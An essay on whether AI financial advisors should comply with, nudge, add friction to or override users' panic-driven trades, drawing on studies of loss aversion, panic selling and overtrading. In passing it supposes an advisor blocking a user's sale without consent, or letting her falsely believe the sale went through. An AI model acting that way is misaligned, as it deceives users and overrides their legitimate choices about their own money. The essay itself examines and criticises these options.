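# Should AI advisors override users' emotionally driven financial choices?

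## The question and the possible responses

An AI advisor is software that gives a person financial advice or acts on their accounts. People sometimes ask it for help with decisions they make while frightened or elated, such as selling all their investments after a market fall, keeping a losing share because a sale would make the loss final, or trading every day to win back last week's losses. The question is how the advisor should respond. It could follow the instruction, argue against it, add a step before the trade goes through, hold the user to a plan they made when calmer, or stop the trade.

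Stockbrokers faced the same question long before AI advisors existed. Unlike a broker, a chat assistant replies within seconds, even at midnight. Brokers could also act on a client's account, which many assistants cannot do.

### Ana's case

Ana is 45 and plans to retire in 20 years. She has $100,000 invested, $80,000 of it in stock funds and $20,000 in bond funds. A stock fund pools many people's money and buys shares in companies, so its value rises and falls with theirs. A bond fund lends pooled money to governments and companies for interest. It usually swings less in value than a stock fund and earns less over the long run. Diversification means holding many different investments so that no single failure does much damage. It protects Ana if one company collapses, but much less if the whole market drops.

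Then stocks fall 25%. Her stock funds are now worth $60,000, her bond funds have not changed in value, and her total is $80,000. At midnight she opens an AI advisor and writes "sell everything".

Her standing plan (the goals, time horizon and risk level she recorded before the fall) calls for 80% in stocks, but the fall has left her with 75%. Rebalancing means trading back to the planned mix by selling whatever has outgrown its share and buying whatever has shrunk. For Ana, that would move $4,000 out of bonds and into stock funds. The advisor therefore has conflicting instructions from her, since the older one implies buying stocks tonight and the newer one implies owning none.

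An advisor can't tell from the words "sell everything" alone why Ana wants to sell. In one variant of the case, she has just lost her job and needs cash. Selling something is then reasonable, though perhaps not everything, since the $20,000 in bonds might cover several months of rent and food. In another, she wants to put the whole $80,000 into a cryptocurrency whose price has been soaring. Her emotion is then closer to excitement than to fear, and the trade raises her risk, whereas the panic sale lowers it. Moving to cash can make her miss a recovery and lose ground to inflation, but she can lose nearly all her money in a single cryptocurrency.

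A fall of 25% is realistic. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about that much between January and October 2022. On 19 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell 2% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 2.3% amid fears that the boom in AI stocks was deflating, according to CBS News' *Stocks plunge as investors take cover amid growing uncertainty* (2026). More than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 lost value that day, and diversifying across stocks does little to soften such a broad drop.

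### Two kinds of AI advisor

A robo-advisor sets and rebalances a portfolio by fixed rules. A new client answers a questionnaire about goals, time horizon and tolerance for losses. The service uses the answers to choose a target mix, buys funds to match, and trades back towards the target when the holdings drift too far from it. If it rebalances at a drift of five percentage points, the fall in Ana's stock funds is just enough to trigger a trade, and the service will automatically buy the $4,000 of stock funds. Her fear affects its trades only if she changes her risk setting or withdraws her money.

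The developer of a language-model assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, first trains a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, then trains it further to give answers that people judge helpful. The assistant can discuss almost any subject in free text, and some versions can also use tools to look up a balance or submit an order. Users don't fill out a questionnaire first. The assistant's information about them comes from what they type, plus whatever the product has stored from earlier conversations or drawn from linked accounts.

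The wording of a request can therefore affect the advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for money advice and gave these to GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's models. When a request mentioned uncertainty about the economy, the model recommended more saving and less stock. This is often sensible and close to what textbook theory would recommend, but it means that a user's worry can shift the advice in a way that it can't with the robo-advisor. Choukhmane and colleagues also point out that robo-advisors are built to improve household financial decisions, while general-purpose language models are not. The advice they collected was mostly sound in outline, but it let portfolios drift where a robo-advisor would have rebalanced, as Vereckey explains in a summary of the work, *AI financial advice is surprisingly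 good*.

AI advisors also differ in whether and where they store a user's standing plan. A robo-advisor cannot start without one. ChatGPT may have one if Ana once mentioned her retirement date and the product saved it. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes "financial memories" that store goals and obligations, which users can view or delete at any time. If she opens a temporary chat instead, ChatGPT does not access her linked accounts. Anyone proposing to hold people to their earlier plans must first establish whether the advisor has a plan on file.

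The law also treats chat assistants and robo-advisors differently. In the United States, robo-advisors generally register as investment advisers and owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the clients' interests first. Morga (2026) reports in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* that certified financial planners have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice and AI tools do not. One planner told her that no AI is a fiduciary, which is right about chat assistants but too broad for robo-advisors.

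### How many people ask

Many Americans use AI tools for financial guidance. The best recent figure comes from a Gallup poll of 5,075 American adults aged 21 and over, conducted in March and April 2026. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that three-quarters of them had sought financial guidance in the past year, and that 18% of those seekers had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude. That is between 13% and 14% of all adults, not the "20% of Americans" that some headlines drew from the same poll. Robo-advisors ranked well down the list of sources.

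Other counts are much higher. Choukhmane and colleagues cite 2025 surveys by Lloyds Banking Group and the research firm J.D. Power that put use at around half of adults in Britain and the United States. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of investors use AI for their decisions, but it surveyed only investors, and SoFi sells investment accounts. OpenAI counts more than 200 million people a month who bring money questions to ChatGPT, including questions about budgeting as well as investing. These numbers measure different things in different groups. Gallup's figure is the safest estimate of how many American adults went to an AI for financial guidance within a year, because Gallup drew its sample at random from a panel built to represent the population.

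About a quarter of guidance-seekers in the two youngest adult generations had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Use was somewhat higher among people whom Gallup classed as financially stressed (21%) than among the financially fulfilled (15%). Gallup measured lasting stress, which is weak evidence about midnight panic, but the difference suggests that the people whom a bad trade would hurt most are somewhat more likely to use these tools. Only about three in ten adults had even some confidence in AI's expertise with money, and 3% had a great deal, so Ana may not trust everything the assistant tells her.

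### What the software can see and do

Until the spring of 2026, a chat assistant had only the information about Ana's money that she gave it. On 14 May, the AI search company Perplexity began letting users link their brokerage, bank and credit card accounts, The Next Web reported, and OpenAI announced its own account links a day later. With a user's permission, ChatGPT can now read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot make changes to the accounts.

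Anthropic followed on 5 November with a test version of Claude Personal Finance for paying subscribers in the United States. It too is read-only. Claude can track bills and flag odd charges, but Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026) notes that it cannot move or invest money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reports that it cannot see investment holdings either. It could therefore find Ana's rent payment but not see the funds she wants to sell. In Japan, the broker Monex began letting customers consult their account information through ChatGPT and Claude in August, according to ケータイ Watch's *マネックス証券、主要証券初となる「MONEX MCP Server」提供開始 ChatGPTやClaudeと口座連携* (2026).

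Some connections go further and place trades. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that customers of the broker Interactive Brokers have been able since October to connect an AI platform that submits orders without their approval for each one. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has a ChatGPT plugin that makes the customer approve every order and a separate connection that trades automatically, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026). The plugin handles stocks and derivatives as well as cryptocurrency, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase ChatGPT Plugin Brings Trading Alongside Portfolio Views* (2026), so the Ana who wants to chase a soaring coin could buy it inside the chat if her money were at Coinbase. Bonk (2026) reported in November, in *You can now tempt fate and give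 your banking information to ChatGPT*, that a new Wallet feature lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases for the user.

The public seems unwilling to go this far. *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money* (Randall, 2026) reports on a survey by FIS, a company that sells financial technology, which found that most Americans are comfortable with AI watching over their money but firmly against letting it spend that money.

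### The responses, in order of force

Suppose an advisor that can place trades receives Ana's message. It could respond in roughly six ways, from the gentlest to the most forceful.

1. Comply. The advisor sells, and makes no attempt to change her mind.
2. Inform. It gives her facts that bear on the choice and leaves the matter there: her stock funds are down $20,000, her bond funds are not down at all, her plan has 20 years to run.
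3. Nudge. It changes how the choice looks while leaving every option open and cheap to take. It might show her the last 20 years of prices before the last 20 days, or list "sell part" above "sell all".
4. Add friction. It puts in a step that she can get past at once, such as a warning, a confirmation screen, or a question about whether something has changed at work.
5. Enforce an earlier commitment. Suppose that last year Ana signed up to a rule that any sale of more than half her holdings waits 48 hours. The advisor applies the rule, and she waits.
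6. Override. Ana agreed to no such rule, and the advisor delays the sale anyway, or blocks it, or sells a tenth of what she asked. She cannot get past this tonight.

These responses overlap. Informing can become nudging, because the advisor has to choose which facts to present. American stocks have eventually recovered from every past crash, but the Dow Jones index took until 1954 to regain its 1929 peak. An advisor that mentions only one of these facts is steering the user. Friction can also grow until it is close to a delay, as it would if Ana had to answer forty questions at midnight instead of clicking through a confirmation screen that takes a second.

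The fifth and sixth courses may feel identical to Ana, because in both she presses the button and nothing sells. They differ in whether she gave permission beforehand, and a good part of the dispute over paternalism (interfering with people for their own good) is about how much that permission can justify. In a weaker version of the fifth course, the advisor proposes a rule and leaves the user to follow it. The sample answers that OpenAI published with its finance feature do this for shopping, proposing a wait of 48 hours before purchases above a set amount, or 24 hours before anything over $75. ChatGPT does not enforce those waits.

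### Refusing to help and preventing the act

"The AI refused" can mean that the advisor will not take part in the sale, or that it prevents the sale by making it impossible for Ana to sell. How much the two differ depends on the advisor's position, and very little on how firmly it words the reply.

ChatGPT with read-only access to Ana's accounts can decline to explain how to liquidate her portfolio. She can then sell through her broker's app or look up the steps online, where 73% of Americans seeking guidance already go. Even if the refusal sounds absolute, it delays her by only a few minutes, so its effect is close to that of friction.

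An assistant with permission to trade still has little power to stop Ana from selling. If it is connected to Interactive Brokers, it can leave her order unsent, but she can log in and place the order herself. The assistant could keep her invested only by letting her believe the sale had gone through, which would deceive her as well as override her choice. Coinbase's approval step wouldn't help it stop her either. The step guards against trades the customer doesn't want, and Ana wants this one, so she will approve it.

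Only the firm that controls the account can actually prevent Ana from selling, whether that is her broker or a robo-advisor that all her orders must pass through. If that firm refuses to sell, she has no other way to do it, so the refusal is an override. Misjudging her therefore does more harm. If a chat assistant wrongly assumes she is panicking when she has lost her job, she is annoyed and goes elsewhere, but if the firm that holds her money makes the same mistake, she may be unable to pay her rent.

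## What panic selling, loss aversion and overtrading cost

Ana could end up short of rent if her sell order is blocked, but selling could also mean missing a market recovery. How much she would lose by selling depends on what the market does next, and research on investors who sold out is more mixed than the usual advice to stay invested suggests. The research also gives some idea of how well software could predict panic sales.

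### Why losses weigh more than gains

The standard account comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose among risks. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as the price they paid for a share, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. A value function turns each gain or loss into a score. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated it as follows, where x is the change in dollars:

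- for a gain, v(x) = x^0.88
- for a loss, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The 2.25 is the weight on losses. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar matter slightly less than the one before, so a loss of $20,000 counts 1.84 times as much as a loss of $10,000. The full theory also adjusts probabilities, because people tend to overrate small chances, but the calculations below leave that out.

These estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions of choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their model to each student's choices separately and reported the medians. They also asked how much a 50-50 bet would have to offer to make up for a possible $100 loss, and the median answer was $202.

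### Why frequent checking makes shares look worse

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, saying he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but added that he would happily take 100 such bets. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, used the story to show that a person's willingness to take a risk depends heavily on when they add up the results.

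Suppose losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, and ignore the exponent. One bet scores:

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = 100 − 112.5 = −12.5

Two bets have three possible results. The colleague wins both and gains $400 (a quarter of the time), wins one and gains $100 (half the time), or loses both and is down $200 (a quarter of the time). Taken together they score:

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.25 × 200 = 100 + 50 − 112.5 = +37.5

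If he scores each bet as it happens, the pair comes to −25. The bets and the money are the same either way, but adding up only at the end lets a win cancel a loss before he feels it. With the exponent restored, one bet scores about −11.8 and two scored together score about +17.9, so he still refuses one and accepts two.

The more often investors check their shares, the more likely they are to see a loss each time. Benartzi and Thaler use an average return of 8% a year for stocks, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20%. If a fund matches those figures and its daily returns are independent and follow a bell curve, someone who checks it daily sees a loss about 49% of the time, compared with 45% for monthly checks and 34% for yearly ones.

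Benartzi and Thaler therefore distinguish the planning horizon (how long the money will stay invested) from the evaluation period (how often the investor checks the result and feels the gain or loss). They call the combination of loss aversion and a short evaluation period myopic loss aversion. Ana's horizon is 20 years, but if she checks her balance every night, her evaluation period is one day. An assistant linked to her accounts makes checking easier.

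They then calculated that, given historical returns and the 1992 estimates, stocks and bonds would look equally attractive to investors who evaluated their portfolios about once a year. That interval is plausible and could explain why people hold bonds even though stocks have earned much more. Benartzi and Thaler acknowledge that this fit can't prove investors think this way, but a later field experiment, described in *Myopic Loss Aversion*, found the same pattern among professional traders.

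Samuelson thought his colleague was inconsistent to refuse one bet but accept a series of them. He proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series cannot rationally accept the series. None of this proves that the colleague should have taken the single bet, because he could also have been consistent by refusing the series.

### How strong is loss aversion?

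Researchers have disputed the 2.25 for years. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average weight of 1.955, close to the original, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. But Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite two much lower figures. Walasek and colleagues found 1.31 across 17 studies in 2024. In 2025, Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data using only the bets with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order, and got 1.07, which is too close to 1 to count as loss aversion.

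The gap comes largely from how researchers measure loss aversion. A common method offers bets with a fixed gain of $100 and possible losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100, then infers how heavily people weigh losses relative to gains from the point at which they start refusing. Since none of the losses exceeds the gain, this method can hardly identify anyone who gives gains more weight. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, calculate that random answers would produce an average loss weight of 3.47. In a $6 version of the original list, only 23% of people accepted an even bet to win or lose $6. When the researchers spread the losses evenly above and below the gain and randomized their order, 51% accepted it.

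The average weight on losses rose with the sums involved, from 1.16 for losses around $40 to 1.54 for losses around $100. Yechiam is an author of three of these sceptical papers, but his experiments suggest that loss aversion grows with the stakes. Ana is down $20,000, far more than the losses in those experiments, so they are weak evidence that she doesn't feel loss aversion.

People also differ in how they weigh losses. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran surveys with real payments on 3,000 Americans chosen to represent the population. They classed about half as loss tolerant, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains. In one survey, 60% accepted an even bet to win $10 or lose $12, which loses money on average. Only 28% of a sample of University of Pittsburgh students took the same bet. Much of the earlier research used students, and loss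 aversion was more common among people who scored well on cognitive tests.

The table puts the competing estimates into Samuelson's bet.

| Weight on losses | Source | One bet | Two bets, scored one at a time | Two bets, scored together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | −12.5 | −25 | +37.5 |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues | +2.25 | +4.5 | +52.25 |
| 1.31 | Walasek and colleagues | +34.5 | +69 | +84.5 |
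| 1.07 | Yechiam and Zeif | +46.5 | +93 | +96.5 |

People reject the single bet only if their weight on losses is above 2, so the colleague's refusal is less typical than the textbook example suggests. Evaluating the two bets together adds 50 × (weight − 1) to their value, which falls to zero at a weight of 1. Below 1 the effect reverses, and frequent checking makes a risky investment look better. The loss-tolerant half of Chapman and colleagues' sample may therefore not need advice to look less often. They held more of their assets in stocks than the other half, gambled more, and had fewer financial assets overall. In the example where Ana wants to put everything into a soaring cryptocurrency, she sounds more like this group.

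How heavily an AI advisor weighs losses can depend on what it has just read. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, a series of coin-toss bets. Without a research paper in the prompt, its choices implied that it weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. That figure rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the summary of Brown and colleagues' paper, which reports strong loss aversion in people, and was 1.04 with the summary of Yechiam and Zeif's paper. The instructions told the model to answer using only the text provided, so some copying was to be expected. Still, an assistant that looks up loss aversion while advising a frightened user might become more cautious simply because it has read that people are loss averse.

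### Keeping losers and selling winners

Many investors hold on to shares that have fallen and sell ones that have risen, though loss aversion alone might suggest that they would sell when prices fall. The same students' answers suggest why. Their median valuation of an even chance of winning $100 was only $36, so most would rather have had a sure $40. They rated an even chance of losing $100 as no worse than a certain loss of $42, so they preferred the gamble to losing $50 for sure. Similarly, an investor who sells a share that has risen takes a certain gain, and one who keeps a share that has fallen is gambling on getting back to even.

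In *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (1998), the economist Terrance Odean used trading records from 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker between 1987 and 1993 to test for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments and keep losing ones. For each day an investor sold shares, he counted how many of the investor's stocks were above their purchase price, how many were below it, and how many of each the investor sold. On those days, investors sold 14.8% of their winners and 9.8% of their losers. Over the following year, the winners they sold outperformed the losers they kept by about 3.4 percentage points on average. The habit costs more in a taxable account, because selling a loser can lower an American investor's tax bill and selling a winner can raise it.

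Prospect theory predicts that Ana will sell or hold depending on her reference point. Suppose her stock funds are equally likely to gain or lose $10,000 over the next month. If she measures from today's balance of $80,000, the possible loss weighs 2.25 times as much as the possible gain, so she sells. If she still measures from $100,000, selling means a certain loss of $20,000, while holding leaves her down either $10,000 or $30,000. Because the exponent makes each additional dollar of loss count for less, holding scores slightly better, and she keeps the funds. Her balance and the odds are the same in both cases, and the advisor can't see which reference point she is using.

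Panic selling and the disposition effect therefore call for opposite corrections. An advisor built to cure the disposition effect would encourage people to sell investments that have fallen, which would be the wrong advice for Ana if she is panicking. One built to prevent panic sales would tell people to hold on, reinforcing the habit of someone who has kept a failing company's shares for six years in the hope of breaking even. A 25% loss alone isn't enough information for an advisor to determine which correction applies.

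### Trading too much

Overtrading has cost some investors more than panic selling or loss aversion, mostly through fees. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 households at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household turned over about 75% of its shares a year and earned 16.4% annually after costs, while the market returned 17.9%. The fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4%. Over six years, $10,000 would have grown to about $26,900 at the market's rate and about $19,100 at the most active traders' rate.

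Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders did about equally well. The difference in their returns after costs came from commissions and the spread between buying and selling prices. Many American brokers have since dropped commissions on ordinary share trades, so the same amount of trading would probably cost less today. But traders still face the spread, taxes on gains and the risk of badly timed trades. People who trade every day to win back last week's losses may also choose worse trades than the average customer did in the 1990s. The gap of 6.5 percentage points is therefore not a reliable estimate of what overtrading costs today.

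### What happened to households that sold out

*When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on panic selling. It covers every trade and monthly balance from 2003 to 2015 for 653,455 accounts, belonging to 298,556 households, at one of the largest American brokers. It counts a panic sale when, in a single month, the value of a household's risky assets falls by at least 90% and the household's net sales equal at least half of what it held at the start of the month.

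Both conditions are necessary. A market crash could wipe out most of a portfolio without the owner making a trade, and a rule based on sales alone could miss someone who sold after prices had already dropped. If the fall and Ana's sale happened in the same month, her stock funds would go from $80,000 to nothing, and her own trade would account for $60,000 (75%) of the decline. She would count, but she wouldn't if she had sold only half.

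By this definition, 26,852 households, or 9.0%, sold in panic at least once, and about four in five of those did so only once. The true share may be higher, because the sample includes only accounts still active at the end of 2015 and so leaves out anyone who sold everything and then closed the account.

In an ordinary month, around 0.1% of active households made such a sale. The rate rose when the market fell sharply, but even at its peak in October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, it was only 0.309% (710 of 229,703 active households).

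The ten months with the highest rates account for 4,455 of the 36,374 "panic" sales. The other seven in eight happened at other times, when presumably many of the sellers were buying a house, paying for a divorce or moving their money elsewhere. The data would record Ana's sale the same way whether she sold because she was frightened or because she had lost her job, and Elkind and colleagues say that their data cannot explain why people sold.

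Panic sellers can lose the most by staying out of the market. After 30.9% of panic sales, the household had not returned to risky assets by the end of 2015. Some of these households had sold only recently, and a household counted as having returned only if it bought back at least half of what it had sold. Households that did return did so within five months in 58.5% of cases. The median seller earned a zero or slightly negative return while out of the market.

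Whether selling hurt them depended on when they did it. Elkind and colleagues worked out what each household would have earned by keeping its old portfolio until the date it came back. People who sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for 15 months typically avoided a further loss of 17%, which would be $10,200 on Ana's $60,000 of stock funds. Those who stayed out for more than 34 months ended up worse off than if they had held, because they missed the recovery. From March 2009 on, prices rose for years, and selling left people worse off almost from the start. In a rapidly worsening market, a panic sale can work like a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price drops to a set level. Getting back in is harder, and Ana's "sell everything" includes no plan for it. If stocks regain their old level while she sits in cash, she misses a rise from $60,000 to $80,000.

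The dollar amounts were mostly smaller than hers. The median portfolio just before a panic sale held about $27,600, and 43% of portfolios held less than $20,000. Those figures don't measure how much the households could afford to lose. A few thousand dollars may matter more to a family with no other savings than $20,000 does to someone wealthier.

Households whose members described their investment experience as excellent were about twice as likely as average to sell out in the crisis months, and those who claimed excellent knowledge were slightly more than twice as likely. An AI advisor that relaxed its safeguards for self-described experts would therefore relax them for a group especially likely to sell out. People over 45, married people and people with more dependents also sold more often. The paper's summary also lists men, but the broker had recorded sex for fewer than 5% of investors,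 and the difference in crisis months was not statistically significant.

Elkind and colleagues call overtrading and the disposition effect near-opposites of panic selling, because overtraders keep buying and selling and people with the disposition effect hold on to losing shares, while panic sellers leave the market altogether. The habits do differ in this way, but the same person can have more than one. In Elkind and colleagues' statistical model, households that did more of their trading within a single day were more likely to panic sell later.

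### Predicting who will sell

Software might be able to act before a panic sale. Elkind and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a household would panic sell in the following month, using age, occupation, past trades, holdings and recent market conditions. Among households not used in training, their preferred version correctly classified 69.5% of those who panic sold and 81.5% of those who didn't.

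That sounds useful until one counts the people. Take 100,000 households in October 2008, when 0.309% sold:

- 309 households sell, and the network flags 69.5% of them, about 215.
- 99,691 do not sell, and it wrongly flags 18.5% of them, about 18,443.
- It flags 18,658 households in all, and 215 of those sell, which is about 1 in 87.

It also misses 94 of the sellers. In an average month, when about 0.131% of households sold, only around 1 flagged household in 204 would sell. Rare events cause this trouble for any predictor, since even a modest error rate among a huge number of non-sellers swamps the few real cases. (A program that always answered "won't sell" would be right 99.869% of the time and no use to anyone.)

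The calculation for October 2008 assumes that the network was as accurate in that month as it was over the whole period, which may well be wrong. Market volatility is one of the inputs, so in a crash the network would probably flag more households of both kinds. Elkind and colleagues also split the data by household and not by date, so the network had already learned from other households' behaviour in October 2008. An advisor in use would have to predict a crash that was not in the training data. I expect it would be less accurate there, though no outside test settles this.

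The harm from false alarms depends on what the advisor does after flagging a household. If it flags 87 households and only one was about to sell, sending them all a calm note about market falls would do little harm, but freezing all 87 accounts would be hard to defend, especially when that one sale might have been the right choice.

When Ana types "sell everything", the advisor needs to find out why she wants to sell. No version of the network could predict her reason, because its training records put people who sold out of fear in the same category as people who needed the cash.

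## When an emotional choice is a mistake

A choice can be emotional, turn out badly or be mistaken without the other two being true. Strong emotion or a bad result therefore doesn't prove that a choice was mistaken, though people often assume it does.

Suppose Ana has lost her job and, in tears, sells $10,000 of her bond funds to cover the rent. The sale is sensible and does her no harm. Her earlier decision to keep 80% of her money in stocks has lost her $20,000 so far, but she made it calmly and for good reasons, knowing that stocks sometimes fall by a quarter. Now suppose she wants somewhere safe for her savings and calmly buys what she thinks is a government bond fund. She has misread the name and bought a fund of technology shares, the opposite of what she wanted, although the shares then double in value.

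Only the fund she misread is a mistake by her own standards, that is, judged by what she was trying to do. Luck can hide a mistake like this. Many households that sold their investments early in the 2008 crisis avoided further losses, and some of them probably sold for poor reasons.

### Four tests for a mistake

"Her own standards" could mean several things. The table applies four possible tests to the three versions of Ana.

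| Test | Sells in fright | Sells after losing her job | Puts everything into a soaring cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it conflict with her standing plan? | Yes | Yes, but the plan assumed a salary | Yes |
| Does it rest on a false belief? | Only if she has a fact wrong | No, unless she overestimates how much cash she needs | Yes if she thinks the price can't collapse, no if she knows it can |
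| Will she regret it? | Probably if prices recover, probably not if they keep falling | Probably not, if she needed the cash | Depends on the price |
| Would she refuse it if informed and calm? | Probably, though she might still sell some | Not if she sells only what she needs | Probably, unless she enjoys the gamble |

Software can easily compare an order with a plan on file, but all three versions of Ana fail this test, including the one who can't pay her rent. The plan may also have been wrong from the start, because people can tick "I can tolerate large losses" on a questionnaire without giving anything up. Rizzo and Whitman (2009) likewise argue in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* that when people say they want to save more, their words alone don't show that they would give anything up to do it. Ana's plan is somewhat better evidence, since she did put $80,000 into stock funds,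 but she may never have held that much through a 25% fall.

An emotional choice is easier to call a mistake when it rests on a false belief. If Ana's funds are ordinary American mutual funds, an order she places at midnight gets the next trading day's closing price. If she thinks she will get last night's price, she is wrong, and the advisor can tell her so. But her belief that the market will fall further is a forecast, and nobody can show tonight that it is false.

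Regret comes too late to help the advisor, and it depends heavily on luck. With the same reasons for selling, Ana could regret the sale if prices rebound or feel clever if they fall again. Regret also changes with time. Rizzo and Whitman cite research by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, who found that guilt over an indulgence fades over the years while regret over missed pleasures grows. Guilt is also a strong emotion, so anyone who distrusts choices made in fear needs a reason to trust regret that comes from guilt.

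Asking what Ana would choose if she were informed and calm gives the most sensible answers in the table. It takes the lost job into account and explains what seems wrong with choosing in a midnight panic. But nobody can observe what she would choose in that state, and calming her down might remove something she has just learned about herself.

### Emotion as information

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known case that people need emotion to decide well. He described patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe who still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous choices about work and money. He proposed that people learn from experience to associate options with bodily feelings, which lead them to avoid a bad option before they have worked out what is wrong with it.

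His team tested the idea with a card game in which two of the four decks offered large wins and even larger losses. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for the bad decks and learned to avoid them, apparently before they could explain why, while the patients kept choosing the bad decks. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Their feelings may therefore have accompanied this knowledge without determining their choices.

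Damasio also helped run an experiment in which emotion made people worse investors. Players could bet $1 on each of 20 coin tosses and received $2.50 if they won. The bet was favourable every time, but healthy players often stopped betting after a loss. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion kept going and ended up with more money.

Players of the card game could learn from dozens of draws, but Ana has lived through only a handful of market crashes, so her fear is poor evidence about where prices will go next. It is much better evidence about how she copes with losing $20,000. When she filled out the questionnaire, she had to imagine such a loss, and she may have misjudged how she would react.

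If she lies awake every night, that harms her, and she might reasonably pay to avoid it. Suppose stocks earn three percentage points a year more than bonds on average. Moving $30,000 of her $60,000 from stock funds into bond funds would cost her about $900 in expected return over the first year, and moving all of it would cost $1,800. Paying $900 for a year of decent sleep isn't obviously a mistake, though she may want to know the amount before she decides.

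### Risk tolerance after a crash

Many investors become more cautious after a crisis. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) compared the answers that 666 clients of an Italian bank gave in the summer of 2007 and in June 2009. The share who wanted no financial risk, even if that meant low returns, rose from 16% to 43%.

The interviewers also asked each client to imagine a room with two doors, one hiding €10,000 and the other nothing. The client could try a door or leave by a service exit with a guaranteed sum. Trying a door is worth €5,000 on average. In 2007 the average client would have accepted about €4,030 instead, and in 2009 about €2,790. The money was hypothetical. The odds were the same in both years, so pessimism about the stock market can't by itself explain the change.

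Lost wealth doesn't explain it well either. The 295 clients who had lost nothing became about as cautious as everyone else. So did retirees and government employees, whose incomes were fairly safe. Guiso and colleagues suspected fear and tested this by showing students a five-minute torture scene from a horror film. These students demanded 27% more compensation for taking a risk than students who hadn't watched it, and the whole effect came from those who disliked horror films.

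The experiment shows that fear unrelated to money can change how much financial risk people say they will take, though Guiso and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prove fear changed the bank clients' answers. If Ana is frightened because of a medical test, her midnight order may have little to do with her portfolio.

Not every survey found the same shift. Guiso and colleagues cite work by Weber and others on customers of an online broker in England, who took less risk between September 2008 and March 2009 although their stated attitudes to risk did not change. Those surveys began after the crisis had started, so the customers may already have become more cautious by then.

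The Italian clients gave their second set of answers several months after stock prices had begun to recover, so a brief panic is an unlikely explanation for their lower tolerance for risk. A robo-advisor relying on their 2007 questionnaires would have kept many of them in riskier investments than they now wanted. But two surveys can't show whether their earlier tolerance eventually returned. An advisor that rewrites Ana's plan after every crash could leave her with a permanently cautious plan because of a fear that lasted a year.

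### The inner rational agent

Many economists define a mistake as a choice someone would not have made under better conditions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Economists who follow this approach try to infer people's "true" preferences from their actual choices by removing the effects of error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

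Software could correct a choice by removing the extra weight a person gives to losses. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a similar proposal for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor would estimate that extra weight from inconsistent answers the patient once gave to a survey, then remove it before choosing. If an advisor did the same for Samuelson's colleague, the score of the single bet he refused would rise from −12.5 to +50, and the advisor would accept the bet for him. This correction treats the extra weight he gives to losing $100 as an error.

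Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent holds the person's real preferences, and the shell distorts them through fear, habit and distraction. Economists who rely on this picture don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The experiment doesn't show which price is right, even though the gap looks irrational.

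Infante and colleagues imagine a man, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then give him perfect reasoning, memory and self-control. He now knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit, but he may still have no rule for weighing the pleasure against the health benefits. If his reasons don't determine which to choose, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is in front.

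Ana has a similar problem. Even if she knew the odds of every market outcome and exactly how many nights she would lie awake, she would still have to decide how much retirement income to give up for better sleep. She may not already have an answer for an advisor to uncover.

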